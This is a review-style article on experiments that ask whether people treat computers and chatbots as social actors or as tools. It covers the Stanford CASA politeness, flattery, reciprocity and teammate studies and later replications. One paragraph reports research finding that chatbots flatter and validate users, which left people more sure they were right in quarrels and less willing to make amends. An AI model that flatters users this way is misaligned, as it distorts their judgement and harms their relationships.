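# Do people treat conversational AI as a social actor or as a tool? The evidence from experiments and use

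## What it means to treat a machine as a social actor or as a tool

Conversational AI is software that people use by talking or typing to it in ordinary language. Its most familiar form is the chatbot. Since late 2022, most new chatbots have run on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce language in reply to a prompt. Suppose a programmer opens a chatbot and types "write some code in php that uses laravel the framework", with no greeting and no "please". The chatbot returns the code, the programmer asks for a change, and when the new version works the programmer types "thank you" and closes the window. The command is a real one from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) found that users who thank a chatbot typically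 do so in their last message, as this programmer does.

A programmer who gives a chatbot a command is using it as a tool, something a person operates to get a result and owes nothing. If the programmer then thanks the chatbot, knowing that nobody is there, they are behaving as if it were a social actor, someone to whom manners apply. Since the 1990s, researchers in communication, psychology and computer science have asked which description fits better and under what conditions people switch from one behaviour to the other.

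### Four things that studies measure

Studies of this question measure different things that are easily confused. They may record what people say a machine is, how they behave towards it, what they expect of it, or what they would like it to be. The same person's results may fit a social actor on one measure and a tool on another.

Some researchers ask people what they think a machine is. For *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), Clark, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 university students and staff about talking to people and to software such as Siri, and one of them said, "I would still think of a conversational agent as a tool." Other researchers use rating scales for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers measure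 anthropomorphism of AI by how far people ascribe experience, agency, consciousness and general human likeness to the system. Both methods collect statements of belief. The people Clark and colleagues interviewed did not have to talk to a machine during the study, so the interviews are not evidence of how they act when they do.

Other evidence comes from the messages people send. For each message in about 295,000 English conversations from a public chat service, Schneider and colleagues counted words such as "please", "thanks" and "sorry", and measured length and reading difficulty. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) sorted about 211,000 requests from WildChat by their wording. They classed a request as conversational if it showed signs of addressing somebody, such as a greeting, a courtesy, or "you" and "I", so "Write an article about jogging." did not count.

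Surveys about politeness are only indirect evidence of behaviour. For YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025), 3,516 US adults gave their opinion on the question in the title. A later YouGov survey, reported in KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries what they regularly do. Their answers are more direct evidence, but they are still self-reports, and someone who thinks courtesy to a program is silly may often type "please" without noticing.

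Expectations are what people think the machine can or will do. Schneider and colleagues, summing up earlier research, write that people expect machines to be predictable and exact and do not expect empathy from them, whereas they expect other people to grasp what goes unsaid. This may come partly from the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume a source has qualities such as accuracy or rigidity simply because it is a machine. But expectations of a machine can also be social. Nass and Reeves (1997) claim in *Social and Natural Interfaces* that everyone expects computers to obey a wide range of social rules.

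Preferences are also separate from expectations, because people can want what they do not expect to get. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examines whether people prefer a chatbot's apology to be rote, to be empathic, or to explain the error. The researchers also asked participants whether they enjoy "small talk" with a chatbot and to explain their answers in their own words, and some described what they take a chatbot to be. The study measures these separately, so a participant can like an empathic apology and still write that a chatbot has no emotions. The two answers are consistent, much as people can enjoy a sad film while knowing it is fiction.

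The hardest case to classify is someone who is polite to a chatbot but regards it as a tool. In Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*, one office worker is polite for the sake of their own character: "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot". Nathan Bos, a Johns Hopkins researcher who studies relations between people and AI, says in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* that he types "please" because it marks what follows as a request, which makes the prompt easier for the model to process. He attributes his "thank you" to a well-mannered upbringing in Michigan. In the same article, a user of OpenAI's developer forum says "please" and "thanks" because that is how one talks to a real person who is helping.

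Only the forum user gives a reason that compares the chatbot to a person, and even that user does not say that it is one. A word count would show the same "please" for all three. Courtesy in a chat log is therefore weak evidence of what a user believes the chatbot is. A lack of courtesy is also weak evidence, since a customer who is rude to a waiter does not doubt that the waiter is human.

### Transactional and social conversation

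The waiter example illustrates another distinction, which Clark and colleagues take from linguistics, between transactional and social conversation. In a transactional conversation, such as buying a train ticket, the parties pursue a practical goal that both know, often within a single encounter. Each has a clear role, and the conversation succeeds if they reach the goal. People have social conversations to build, maintain or strengthen a relationship. These range from a greeting in a corridor to a long evening between friends. They have no task to complete, though they may produce trust and shared knowledge.

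Real conversations mix the two. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) helps show how by dividing the goals that people pursue in parallel in any conversation into task goals (getting the thing done), communication goals (making sure that each side understands the other) and relationship goals (setting how friendly, formal or dominant the interaction will be). The programmer's command serves a task goal. The request for a change partly serves a communication goal, since it repairs a misunderstanding. "Thank you" serves a relationship goal if the programmer means it as courtesy, but it may only signal that the code works and the exchange is over.

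A person can have a transactional conversation with a chatbot without treating it as a tool. People have transactional conversations with other people every day, and they still greet the ticket clerk and may apologise for having no change. Comparing a curt command to a chatbot with a chat between friends therefore tells us little. The useful comparison is with what the same person would have typed to a human doing the same job. Logs of chatbot conversations do not contain that comparison, but an experimenter can build it into a study.

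### Cue experiments and partner experiments

Most of the experiments grew out of work at Stanford University, where the communication professor Clifford Nass led the development of the view that computers are social actors (CASA). On this view, people apply social rules to computers while knowing that they are machines. Nass and his department colleague Byron Reeves argued more broadly in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond to media, including television, much as they respond to real people and places. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, worked with Nass on whom computer users think they are dealing with, and later developed the idea of the machine heuristic.

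Nass and Reeves built their case on cue experiments. A social cue is a feature of a machine, such as words, a voice, a name or a role, that people associate with humans. A cue experiment varies such a feature, or the setting in which people meet the machine, and looks for the response that people would give a person. The computer scientist Paul Dourish describes the method in a review of *The Media Equation*. Researchers pick a rule from a social science textbook about how people treat each other, find the experiment behind it, and repeat that experiment with a machine in place of one of the people. One such rule is that people like those whose personalities resemble their own. To test it, the Stanford group wrote programs that seemed extrovert or introvert, had extrovert and introvert people use them, and asked for their opinions. If each group prefers the program that resembles it, people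 are applying the rule to a machine.

Such an experiment has two strengths. Participants know that they are using a computer, so deception about the partner cannot affect the result. The evidence also does not depend on what people report about themselves, which matters because the hypothesis is that they respond without reflection. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argue that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning automatically and without considering whether the rules fit the case. If that is right, people who treat computers socially will sincerely deny it, so asking them cannot settle the question.

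A cue experiment does not include a human for comparison. Suppose people rate a computer's performance at 8 out of 10 when that same computer asks for the rating, and at 7 when a different computer asks. A rule of politeness would explain the extra point. But people might give a human teacher a 9 when the teacher asks in person and a 6 when a stranger asks, in which case the computer gets a third as much courtesy as a person. The cue experiment cannot detect this difference, because its only human figures come from an older study with other participants and usually another task. It can show that people apply a social rule to machines, but concluding that they treat machines like people requires more evidence.

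Dourish doubts even the more modest reading. Someone who throws down a newspaper in anger is not treating the newspaper as a social actor, and someone who looks at an office door to decide whether to enter is not responding socially to the door. Other people gave both objects their social meaning, and a computer user may likewise be responding to whoever wrote the program. Dourish adds that a laboratory is itself a social situation, in which the wish to be a good participant may affect people's behavior more than the machine does. Nass had anticipated the point about programmers. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants in one study the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people were thinking of the programmers all along,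 the two groups should respond alike.

In a partner experiment, the partner behaves identically for everyone, but some participants believe it is a human and others believe it is a machine. Shechtman and Horowitz ran a particularly clear one. They asked 130 undergraduates to imagine that a plane crash had stranded them in the desert, and to rank twelve salvaged items, such as a flashlight and a litre of water, by their value for survival. Each participant then went alone into a room with a computer and discussed the items one at a time by typing. The experimenter told half the groups that they would discuss their rankings with "a computer program" and the rest that they would discuss them with each other. In fact, every reply came from the same table of prepared comments, after the same kind of delay. Two coders who did not know what the participants believed then counted, among other things,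 the compliments, commands, questions and insults in the transcripts.

Because the replies came from one source, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the belief about the partner. As the ticket clerk example requires, the task and the words stay the same, with and without a person supposedly at the other end. Shechtman and Horowitz also varied the partner's manner. Some participants met a partner who gave blunt orders ("Put it higher"), and others met one who made the same points as deferential suggestions. Varying both the belief and the manner let them test whether bluntness provokes people as much when they believe it comes from a program as when they believe it comes from a student next door. An experiment that varied only one of the two could not test this.

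Partner experiments also have weaknesses, and they work only while participants believe what they are told about their partner. Shechtman and Horowitz began with 142 people and excluded 12 who had become suspicious, ten of them from the group told they were talking to a human. The results also need careful interpretation. If people write more warmly to the supposed human, they may still have been quite warm to the machine. A cue experiment that finds politeness to a computer and a partner experiment that finds less politeness to a computer than to a person can therefore both be right. If both groups behave alike, the task may have been too dry for anyone to bother with manners.

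### From the desktop program to the chatbot

Most of the founding experiments used a 1990s desktop computer running a fixed program that displayed prepared text, accepted a narrow range of answers and remembered nothing from one user to the next. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, contrast this with current chatbots, which compose a new reply to whatever the user types and may remember earlier conversations. Users respond in part to a version of the chatbot that their own past messages have shaped, so their partner in the 500th conversation is noticeably different from the one in the tenth. Fabes and colleagues also observe that some people use a chatbot purely as a tool while others seek companionship from it, and that the same person may do both at different times.

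Large language models affect both kinds of experiment. A researcher in the 1990s could start from a nearly bare machine and add one social cue. A chatbot built on a large language model already has fluent language, a name and usually an obliging manner, so the researcher can strengthen or weaken cues but cannot start without them. Partner experiments become easier in one way, because a language model can keep up an open conversation whether participants are told it is a person or a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz had to limit the conversation to twelve structured exchanges so that canned comments would seem to fit.

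The description has become less stable, though. To a student in 2003, "a computer program" meant something that could hardly hold a conversation. A participant today who hears "an AI" may think of a particular chatbot they used that morning. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out that people form their beliefs about such systems largely by conversing with them, and that they compare the systems with one another as well as with human beings. Two experiments twenty years apart can therefore use the same word for the machine while their participants imagine quite different partners.

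## How social cues draw social responses from people

The Stanford researchers first looked for social responses to computers in everyday politeness. A student will probably describe a lesson more kindly to the teacher who gave it than to a stranger, to spare the teacher's feelings. In *Computers are social actors* (1994), Nass, Steuer and Tauber reported that people show a desktop computer the same politeness.

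### The politeness experiment

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, later repeated the experiment without getting the same result, and describes each step from the original scripts. Each participant sat alone at a computer that showed only text. The computer began by tutoring them with twenty facts about American life, such as "Forty-three percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date", and after each one the participant marked how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had told them that the program would use these answers to choose further facts from a stock of a thousand, but everyone saw the same twenty in the same order. The false explanation was meant to make people feel that they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

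Participants then took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions. The computer marked it, gave everyone the same score of eight out of twelve, and praised its own teaching as it went. After a question about teenagers and rock music, for example, it said that it had supplied very useful facts and that "this computer performed extremely well". This self-praise made it clear that a favorable opinion of the computer would be the polite one.

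Finally, participants rated the tutoring and the marking on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly". Ten people did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten with pencil and paper. The researchers had removed most of what might make the computer seem human. It had no face, voice or name, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

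People who stayed at the same computer rated it 5.6 out of 10 on average, while people who moved to another computer rated the first one 4.5. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less from person to person, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 per adjective, compared with 2.5 on the other computer. The researchers had predicted this too, because polite answers vary less than candid ones.

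The published statistics imply that the 1.1-point gap between the two groups, on a ten-point scale, was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. Heyselaar calculated that an experiment needs 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, half a standard deviation. With ten in each group, an experiment would usually miss an effect of that size, so clear results from such small experiments tend to exaggerate the effect.

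Reeves and Nass describe the first round a little differently in *The Media Equation*. In their account, 22 people took part, the second computer stood across the same room, and people rated the original computer higher on 20 of 22 adjectives when it asked about itself. To check whether the second computer's position could have caused the difference, they replaced that computer with a paper questionnaire. People were again more favourable on the original computer. But people may answer differently on paper and on a screen, so Heyselaar left the paper version out.

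*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two experiments, one with text and one with speech, each with thirty people, that found the same pattern. Reeves and Nass add that speech produced no more politeness than text, and conclude that people need very little prompting to respond socially. But with only about ten people in each group, the experiments were too small to show whether voice and text differ moderately. The safer conclusion is that text was enough to draw a social response.

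### Praise, criticism and voices

Being franker at the second computer makes sense only if people treat the two computers as separate parties, like a teacher and a stranger. Nass, Steuer and colleagues examined this more directly in *Machines, Social Attributions, and Ethopoeia* (1994). They had 22 college students, all used to computers, go through identical tutoring and testing sessions. The computer then praised its own performance to some students and criticised it to others. Students who heard the praise thought the computer was more helpful and responsive, and gave it more credit for their test scores.

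This result alone is weak evidence of a social response, because a shopper who reads "excellent" on a label may also think better of the product without any feeling towards the label. The researchers therefore ran a larger experiment with 44 students, in which either the computer that had done the tutoring or a different one gave the praise or criticism. Students considered praise from another computer friendlier and more valid than self-praise. They found a computer friendlier when it criticised itself than when it criticised another, and they judged computers that criticised smarter than those that praised. People apply all three rules to each other, but the students said that nobody should apply them to computers.

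The label explanation fits this pattern less well. A customer trusts an independent review more than an advertisement because the reviewer has no stake in the sale. Two machines in one laboratory, running programs from the same researchers, are not independent in that sense. To prefer one machine's praise of the other, students had to treat each machine as having a self to promote. Nass and colleagues call this "ethopoeia". Unlike anthropomorphism, it means responding to a computer as if it had a self while believing that it has none.

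*Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), also from the Stanford group, reports that people treated different voices as distinct agents, even without a separate machine for each. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) then tested whether people would apply gender stereotypes to a computer when its voice was the only hint of gender. They tested three stereotypes on 40 people, including the idea that women know more about love and relationships and men more about computers. All three appeared in the ratings, although the researchers had not deceived anyone about where the voices came from.

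Stereotyping, however, is a different kind of response from politeness. Someone who is polite to a computer behaves as if they owed it something, but a person who thinks a female voice sounds more knowledgeable about relationships may only be applying an association they have with female voices. They could do that just as easily with a recorded announcement. The gender experiment is good evidence that people still apply such associations when a machine is talking, but weaker evidence that they treat the machine as a social actor.

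Flattery is a closer test of the original question, because a compliment ought to lose its value once the listener knows that nobody means it. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer. The computer gave one group sincere praise, another group praise that they knew had nothing to do with their work, and the rest generic feedback. Compared with the people who received generic feedback, those who received empty praise felt better, thought they had done better, and liked the interaction and the computer more. Their responses resembled those of the people who received sincere praise. With about fourteen people per group, a real difference between sincere and empty praise could have gone undetected, but the advantage of empty praise over generic feedback is still surprising.

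Outside the laboratory, today's chatbots also tend to flatter their users by agreeing with them and validating them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel. Participants who read a flattering response to a hypothetical dispute were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The same happened when people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a live model. Participants in the 1997 study knew that the compliments were arbitrary, but a chatbot's approval refers to what the user has just written, so it is much easier to take for a judgement. That could make it persuasive as information, whether or not the user responds to the chatbot socially.

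### Returning a favour

Giving a generous rating takes little effort, so Fogg and Nass looked for a social rule that would make people do some work. They chose reciprocity, the rule that people should help those who have helped them. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997) describes their experiment with 76 people and two tasks that seemed unrelated.

In the opening task, the computer appeared to search the web for information that the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. Participants then saw an on-screen request to help a computer in return by comparing colours, supposedly to build a palette that matched human perception. They could compare as many or as few colours as they liked. Half did this on the computer they had just used, and half on an identical one.

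Fogg and Nass found that after useful search results, people who stayed with the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons for it, while those who moved to a different computer made 5.9. The people who stayed also worked longer, at 104 seconds against 60, and made fewer mistakes. There were signs of retaliation too. After poor search results, people who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than those who moved, and they were in a worse mood.

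Retaliation rules out a simple non-social explanation. People might do more work at a computer they already know, or less after the interruption of changing seats. But then people who stayed at the same computer should also have done more work after bad results, and they did less than those who moved. The size of the reciprocity effect is harder to trust. Fogg and Nass report a t statistic of 14.6 for the number of comparisons, which would mean that people within each group typically differed by only about one comparison. That is hard to believe for a task that anyone could stop at any time. The figure may be a mislabeled F statistic. For two groups F is the square of t, so the difference would still be significant, but the groups would overlap far more.

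The effect also depended on the country. In his lecture *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, Nass reports that the experiment produced the same attitudes in Japan as in the United States, but Japanese participants helped the second computer as readily as the one that had helped them. Nass suspected that people in a more collectivist culture felt obliged to the helper's whole group, and that computers of the same brand counted as one group. The researchers ran the experiment again with a PC and a Mac, and people helped a second computer less when it was a different brand than when it was the same brand.

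Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, found no reciprocity when they repeated part of the work at the University of Utah. Their computer offered advice on the desert survival problem, the ranking task that Shechtman and Horowitz had also used. The helpful version appeared to search 647 database entries for 22 seconds and returned relevant facts, and the participant scored 47 out of 50. The unhelpful version stopped searching after two seconds, returned trivia about the history of the flashlight, and left the participant with 13 points. Both versions then asked the participant to rank colours by brightness. Among 54 people, those who had used the helpful version did no more ranking than those who had used the unhelpful one. More agreeable people did less for the helpful computer, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

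This is a real failure, but it does not settle the matter. Gerritsen and colleagues had no group that moved to a different computer, so they could not repeat the comparison on which Fogg and Nass relied. The number of favours also varied widely, with a mean of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 11.5, even after the researchers removed seven people who did an extreme number. With that much variation, they could easily have missed a difference of five comparisons.

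### Computers as teammates

The Japanese result suggests that even a brand name can lead people to see a computer as part of a group. Nass, Fogg and Moon had already tested a team name in the United States and found no effect. *Can computers be teammates?* (1996) reports on 56 undergraduates who worked on the desert survival problem with a computer. Social psychologists had found that giving people a shared label or tying their results together can make them feel part of a team. The researchers tried both methods with people and computers.

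Researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with a teammate called the "blue computer". They told the other half that each of them was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Within each group, the researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

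Each student ranked the twelve salvaged items and then exchanged views with the computer about each one. The program made its own ranking by altering the student's in a fixed way, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. For example, the item a student placed second always came fifth in the computer's list. The computer also displayed the same arguments to everyone. Afterwards the students ranked the items again and filled in questionnaires.

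Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team. They considered the computer more similar to themselves and its information better and friendlier. They also changed their behaviour, moving their final rankings closer to the computer's. The blue team label had none of these effects.

The shared evaluation and the label differed clearly in their F values, which compare the difference between groups with the ordinary variation within them. If a manipulation does nothing, F will usually be around 1 or below, and in an experiment of this size it has to exceed about 4 to be significant. For the shared evaluation, F ranged from 4.9 for the friendliness of the information to 27.9 for how cooperative students felt. For the label, it stayed below 1 on all seven measures. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only when people take it as a sign that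 they depend on one another.

Later accounts sometimes attribute the effect to the team label. VentureBeat's *new book says we relate to our computers like humans*, an article about a book by Nass, describes experiments in which researchers tied a red or blue cloth around each computer, and people then rated the computer on their own "team" as better, faster and more helpful. The article either reverses the finding of the 1996 experiment or describes a different experiment with a conflicting result, in which case the published result is the one reported with numbers.

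A shared evaluation also gives people a practical reason to care about the computer. Someone who could lose marks because of a bad computer will pay attention to how it works and may prefer to think well of it. This could explain the students' interest in the computer's advice, but it less easily explains why they felt the computer was similar to them. In a footnote, Nass and colleagues consider whether all their questionnaire measures might reflect a generally good or bad feeling, but they reject the idea because most of the measures did not correlate highly with one another. The change in the rankings is still the strongest evidence, since it does not depend on how students described their own feelings.

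### How cues might trigger the rules

In each of these experiments, people did something they would have called silly. When Reeves and Nass explained the politeness experiment to their participants afterwards, all of them confidently denied that they had changed their ratings, or ever would, to be polite to a computer. In the announcement for a 1992 talk at Stanford, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass wrote that people with plenty of computer experience "exhibit anthropomorphism". By 1996 he and Reeves had dropped that explanation, because they understood anthropomorphism as a mistaken belief, and their participants did not hold that belief.

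Nass and Moon explain people's social responses to computers as mindlessness, an idea they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People learn some social rules so thoroughly that a few cues are enough to trigger them. For example, someone can say "sorry" after bumping into a chair without thinking it has feelings.

Em Griffin's textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory* quotes Nass on which cues are enough to draw a social response: computers use language, respond to what the user has done before, fill roles that used to belong to humans, and may speak in human-sounding voices. The tutoring computer had the first three, since it wrote in sentences, appeared to adapt to the participant's answers, and did a teacher's job. Reeves and Nass believe that people are cautious in such cases and follow the rule of thumb "When in doubt, treat it as human".

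Griffin describes one of the group's personality experiments, in which a small amount of text was enough to draw social responses. The researchers programmed two computers to give the same advice on the desert problem in different styles. "Max" stated its opinions with certainty and always went first. "Linus" went second and put its advice as a hesitant suggestion. Students readily described Max as domineering and Linus as timid. Dominant and submissive students each felt more attracted to the computer whose style resembled their own, as the rule about similar personalities predicts.

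Nass and Moon also include cases without any conversation among their examples of mindless responses. In one experiment, people watched the same news and entertainment programmes either on a television set described as a specialist in one kind of programme or on a set for both. They thought the programmes were better on the specialist set. According to Nass and Moon, people who accept the label "specialist" stop thinking about whether a television can be one. This response is certainly thoughtless, but a television set has no language of its own, does not adapt to anyone and does not take turns. If the same process explains this result and people's responses to computers, then mindlessness covers much more than social behaviour, and a mindless response to a computer need not be a social one.

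The account also has a gap in its evidence about the cues. The politeness and reciprocity experiments varied which computer asked the question, and the teammate experiment varied what students believed about their evaluation. None removed the language, the interactivity or the human role to see whether the response disappeared. The researchers inferred that these cues matter because the computers had them. The one cue they added in the politeness experiments, a voice, made no measurable difference.

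Reeves and Nass also state that people can treat a computer purely as a tool if they make the effort, though this is difficult when they are tired or distracted. A study could test this by giving some participants a second task and checking whether they are more polite to the computer. The experiments described here did not do so, and their main evidence that people respond mindlessly is that participants sincerely denied having been polite. That denial is consistent with the theory, but participants would also deny it if they were right and something other than politeness had raised their ratings.

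### Ignorance and the programmer

One rival explanation Nass and colleagues took especially seriously was that participants did not understand that computers lack feelings. To exclude it, the researchers recruited people who used computers every day, many of whom wrote their own programs. These people said that social rules do not apply to computers, but they rated the computers as if the rules applied.

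This is convincing evidence that people do not respond socially out of a mistaken belief that computers have feelings, since nobody who programs computers thinks a low mark will hurt a statistics tutoring program. It is weaker evidence that experience makes no difference. Heyselaar points out that in the early 1990s extensive experience meant e-mail and word processing, and that hardly any participant would have met a computer that praised itself or asked for an opinion.

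Dourish raised the other rival explanation, that people respond through the machine to whoever wrote the program. One of Reeves and Nass's two arguments against it is that when they asked participants whether they had thought about the programmer, none said yes. This should carry little weight, because Reeves and Nass insist elsewhere that people cannot report what guides their social responses to computers. If participants are wrong when they deny being polite, they might also be wrong about whom they were being polite to.

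The better argument is that participants who had used two computers all assumed that one person had programmed both. If they had been sparing that person's feelings, they should have been just as kind on the second computer, and they were not. Some doubt remains, because moving to another computer might have made the programmer seem further away, just as a guest may praise the cook more warmly at the table than in a survey the next day.

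Sundar and Nass tested this directly with participants who believed they were dealing with either the computer or its programmers. The two groups' responses differed significantly. They then repeated the experiment, replacing the programmer with an imagined person in another room, and the groups differed again.

This is the strongest evidence against the programmer explanation in its simple form, in which users consciously address the programmer. But both groups were told whom they were dealing with, so the experiments don't show what people assume when nobody tells them. Users might still have a vague sense that somebody made the system and would like it to do well, and that could be enough to make them uncomfortable being blunt.

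### Students, small groups and the missing human

Most of the groups in these experiments had between ten and twenty people, nearly all of them American college students. Reeves and Nass answer that the findings agree across thirty-five studies, and that all kinds of people respond in the same way, including children, business people and technology experts. Agreement across so many studies is stronger evidence than any single result, but the studies came from one research programme with one way of working, and readers cannot know how many failed attempts went unpublished. In the lecture that describes the Japanese experiment, Nass lists "U.S. only" among the deficiencies of the media equation. Chiasson (2004), a thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, tested praise, team formation and politeness with children and found little evidence of the effects.

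A larger problem for the claim that people treat computers as they treat other people is that these experiments had no human comparison. No participant rated a human tutor, received compliments from a human partner or shared an evaluation with a human teammate. Reeves and Nass nevertheless write that participants gave computers "the same polite treatment that they would give to another human". Fogg and Nass compare their flattery results with flattery from humans "as described in the psychology literature", and Nass, Fogg and Moon make the same kind of comparison for teams. When Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared a computer interviewer with a supposedly human one, participants deferred more to the "human" and tried harder to please it.

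## Why people respond socially, and whether the response wears off

Reeves and Nass (1996) did not expect social responses to computers to fade. Their book opens with people whose confusion is easy to excuse. Many preschool children say that a bag of popcorn on television would spill if somebody turned the set upside down, and a computer novice says "Hello" back to an animated dog on the screen. Reeves and Nass then argue that everyone responds this way, whatever their age or knowledge. In their account, anything that showed rich social behaviour was alive and usually human for nearly all of human history, so people evolved to react to social signals at once, without checking where they came from. On this reasoning, thirty years is too short for a different reaction to evolve, so people in the 2020s should respond to a computer much as people did in the 1990s.

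Other explanations allow the response to change. If the response is a learned habit, years of using computers might teach people a different one. If people respond warmly to a talking machine because it is new, the warmth should fade. If they respond socially to machines that seem humanlike or hard to predict, the response depends largely on the machine.

### The politeness experiment, thirty years on

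In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The 132 participants were 22.7 years old on average, and about three-quarters were women. After the tutoring session, 74 of them rated it on the computer that had taught them and 58 on an identical computer in the next room. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 10, whereas the 1994 groups had given 5.6 and 4.5 respectively. In 1994 ratings had also varied less from person to person on the tutoring computer, but in the 2022 study the average standard deviation was 2.2 on that computer and 2.1 on the other.

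Researchers often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In the replication *d* was −0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from about −0.38 to 0.31. The 1994 result corresponds to a *d* of about 1.5, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.6. The two ranges do not overlap, so the replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but it does not exclude a small one. An experiment needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.3, and the replication had groups of 74 and 58.

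The original experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. With ten people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of a significant result only if the true *d* was about 1.3. If the true *d* was 0.3, the chance was about one in ten, and any significant result would overstate the effect at least threefold, because with groups that small the observed *d* must be at least about 0.94 to be significant.

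These numbers could mean that people in the early 1990s were much more polite to computers than students are now, or that they were only slightly polite and the first experiment exaggerated the effect, in which case little has worn off. Heyselaar's title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, implies that it once did. The Stanford group's two later politeness experiments make it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but those experiments were just as small.

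### The computer in the next room

Heyselaar points out that people may no longer treat two computers as separate parties, because they tend to assume that all devices are connected through the cloud. A participant who thought the tutoring computer had access to the ratings typed next door might have given polite ratings in both rooms.

The averages are at least compatible with this. If people had stopped being polite, both groups might have been as frank as the people who changed computers in 1994, who gave an average of 4.5. Instead, both gave almost exactly the same rating as the polite group in 1994. This is only a hint, since Dutch students in 2022 may have had a different idea of what deserves a 5. The paper questionnaires that Heyselaar left out would have helped, because people don't expect a computer to read what they write on paper.

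Hong and Sundar raised a related problem in 2011 in *Social Responses to Computers in Cloud Computing Environment*. They found that people working in the cloud judge a system by the companies that provide it over the internet, not by the machine in front of them. Participants could therefore see two desktops on one university network as the same provider, in which case changing rooms would not make them more frank. Participants in the Japanese version of the reciprocity experiment likewise seemed to treat both computers as one group.

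Even in the 1990s the physical machine was a fairly weak sign of who was speaking. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) cites an early Stanford experiment that varied both the voice and the computer it came from. The voice had more effect than the computer on how accurate and fair people thought an evaluation was. Heyselaar's experiment varied only the computer.

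Heyselaar also cautions that the experiment used a modern desktop because the original model was unavailable, and that politeness is only one of the social rules the Stanford group tested. Reciprocity and responses to flattery might have lasted longer or disappeared sooner.

### Age and upbringing

If people have learned not to respond socially to computers, those who grew up without computers should have learned it less thoroughly. In an experiment by Gerritsen and colleagues, students did not return a computer's help with favours. The researchers suggested in 2012 that these students differed from the students tested in 1997 because they had grown up with computers. They proposed testing older participants with an older computer.

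A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed the CASA effect, while older adults still did, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The researchers think that familiarity has made younger people less sensitive to social cues from computers.

People in their forties in the mid-2020s were children or teenagers when the Stanford group ran its first experiments, so the idea is plausible. But comparing age groups at one point in time cannot separate the effect of growing up before the internet from the effect of being middle-aged. If familiarity explained the effect, people over 51 should respond at least as strongly, since they first used computers even later in life. It is odd, then, that the effect was clearest in such a narrow age band.

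*Being a nice partner* describes a similar split with conversational agents, which were newer than desktops. Twenty-five people aged 60 or over and 26 younger adults talked to an agent, then gave their opinion of it to either the agent or a human experimenter. Older people rated the agent as more pleasant when it asked them itself, while younger people gave similar ratings whoever asked. But because the other interviewer was a person and not another machine, the older participants may have played down their enjoyment to the researcher rather than exaggerated it to the agent.

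People's own accounts of their manners suggest a different age pattern. Speech Technology's *Not So Natural Language* reports a US survey in which Millennials, who are younger than most of the preprint's responsive group, tended to show the most respect towards AI, while Boomers thought it less important. This does not contradict the experiments, because someone who believes in being respectful to AI may still give an honest rating. But it is a reason not to assume that courtesy towards AI is disappearing with older generations.

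Children who grew up with computers provide another check. In *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, Chiasson (2004) studied 39 children aged 10 to 12 in Saskatoon and 33 university students. Nine in ten of the children used a computer at home. Both groups played a guessing game in which the computer might praise them, worked on a desert survival problem with or without the computer as a teammate, and rated an animal tutorial in a version of the politeness experiment. The children gave high ratings whatever the computer did. The only significant effect on them was in the number of choices they changed during the team task, the one measure that did not rely on a questionnaire. The adults responded to praise but showed few differences in the other two tasks.

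Chiasson suspects that the children were happy to play a new game, or gave the answers they thought were correct. If nearly everyone gives top marks, politeness cannot raise the scores. An earlier dissertation by Cheryl Campanella Bracken, which Chiasson describes, found a social response in children aged 8 to 10. Those whom the computer praised liked it more and remembered more of a story they had read. Growing up with computers therefore does not reliably remove the effect, and the task and the measure may matter as much as the participants' generation.

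### Does the response depend on novelty?

Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to technology only while it is emerging. A computer that praised itself was new to participants in the first experiments. On this account, people stop treating machines as social actors once the machines become ordinary, and this will happen with today's chatbots and robots too.

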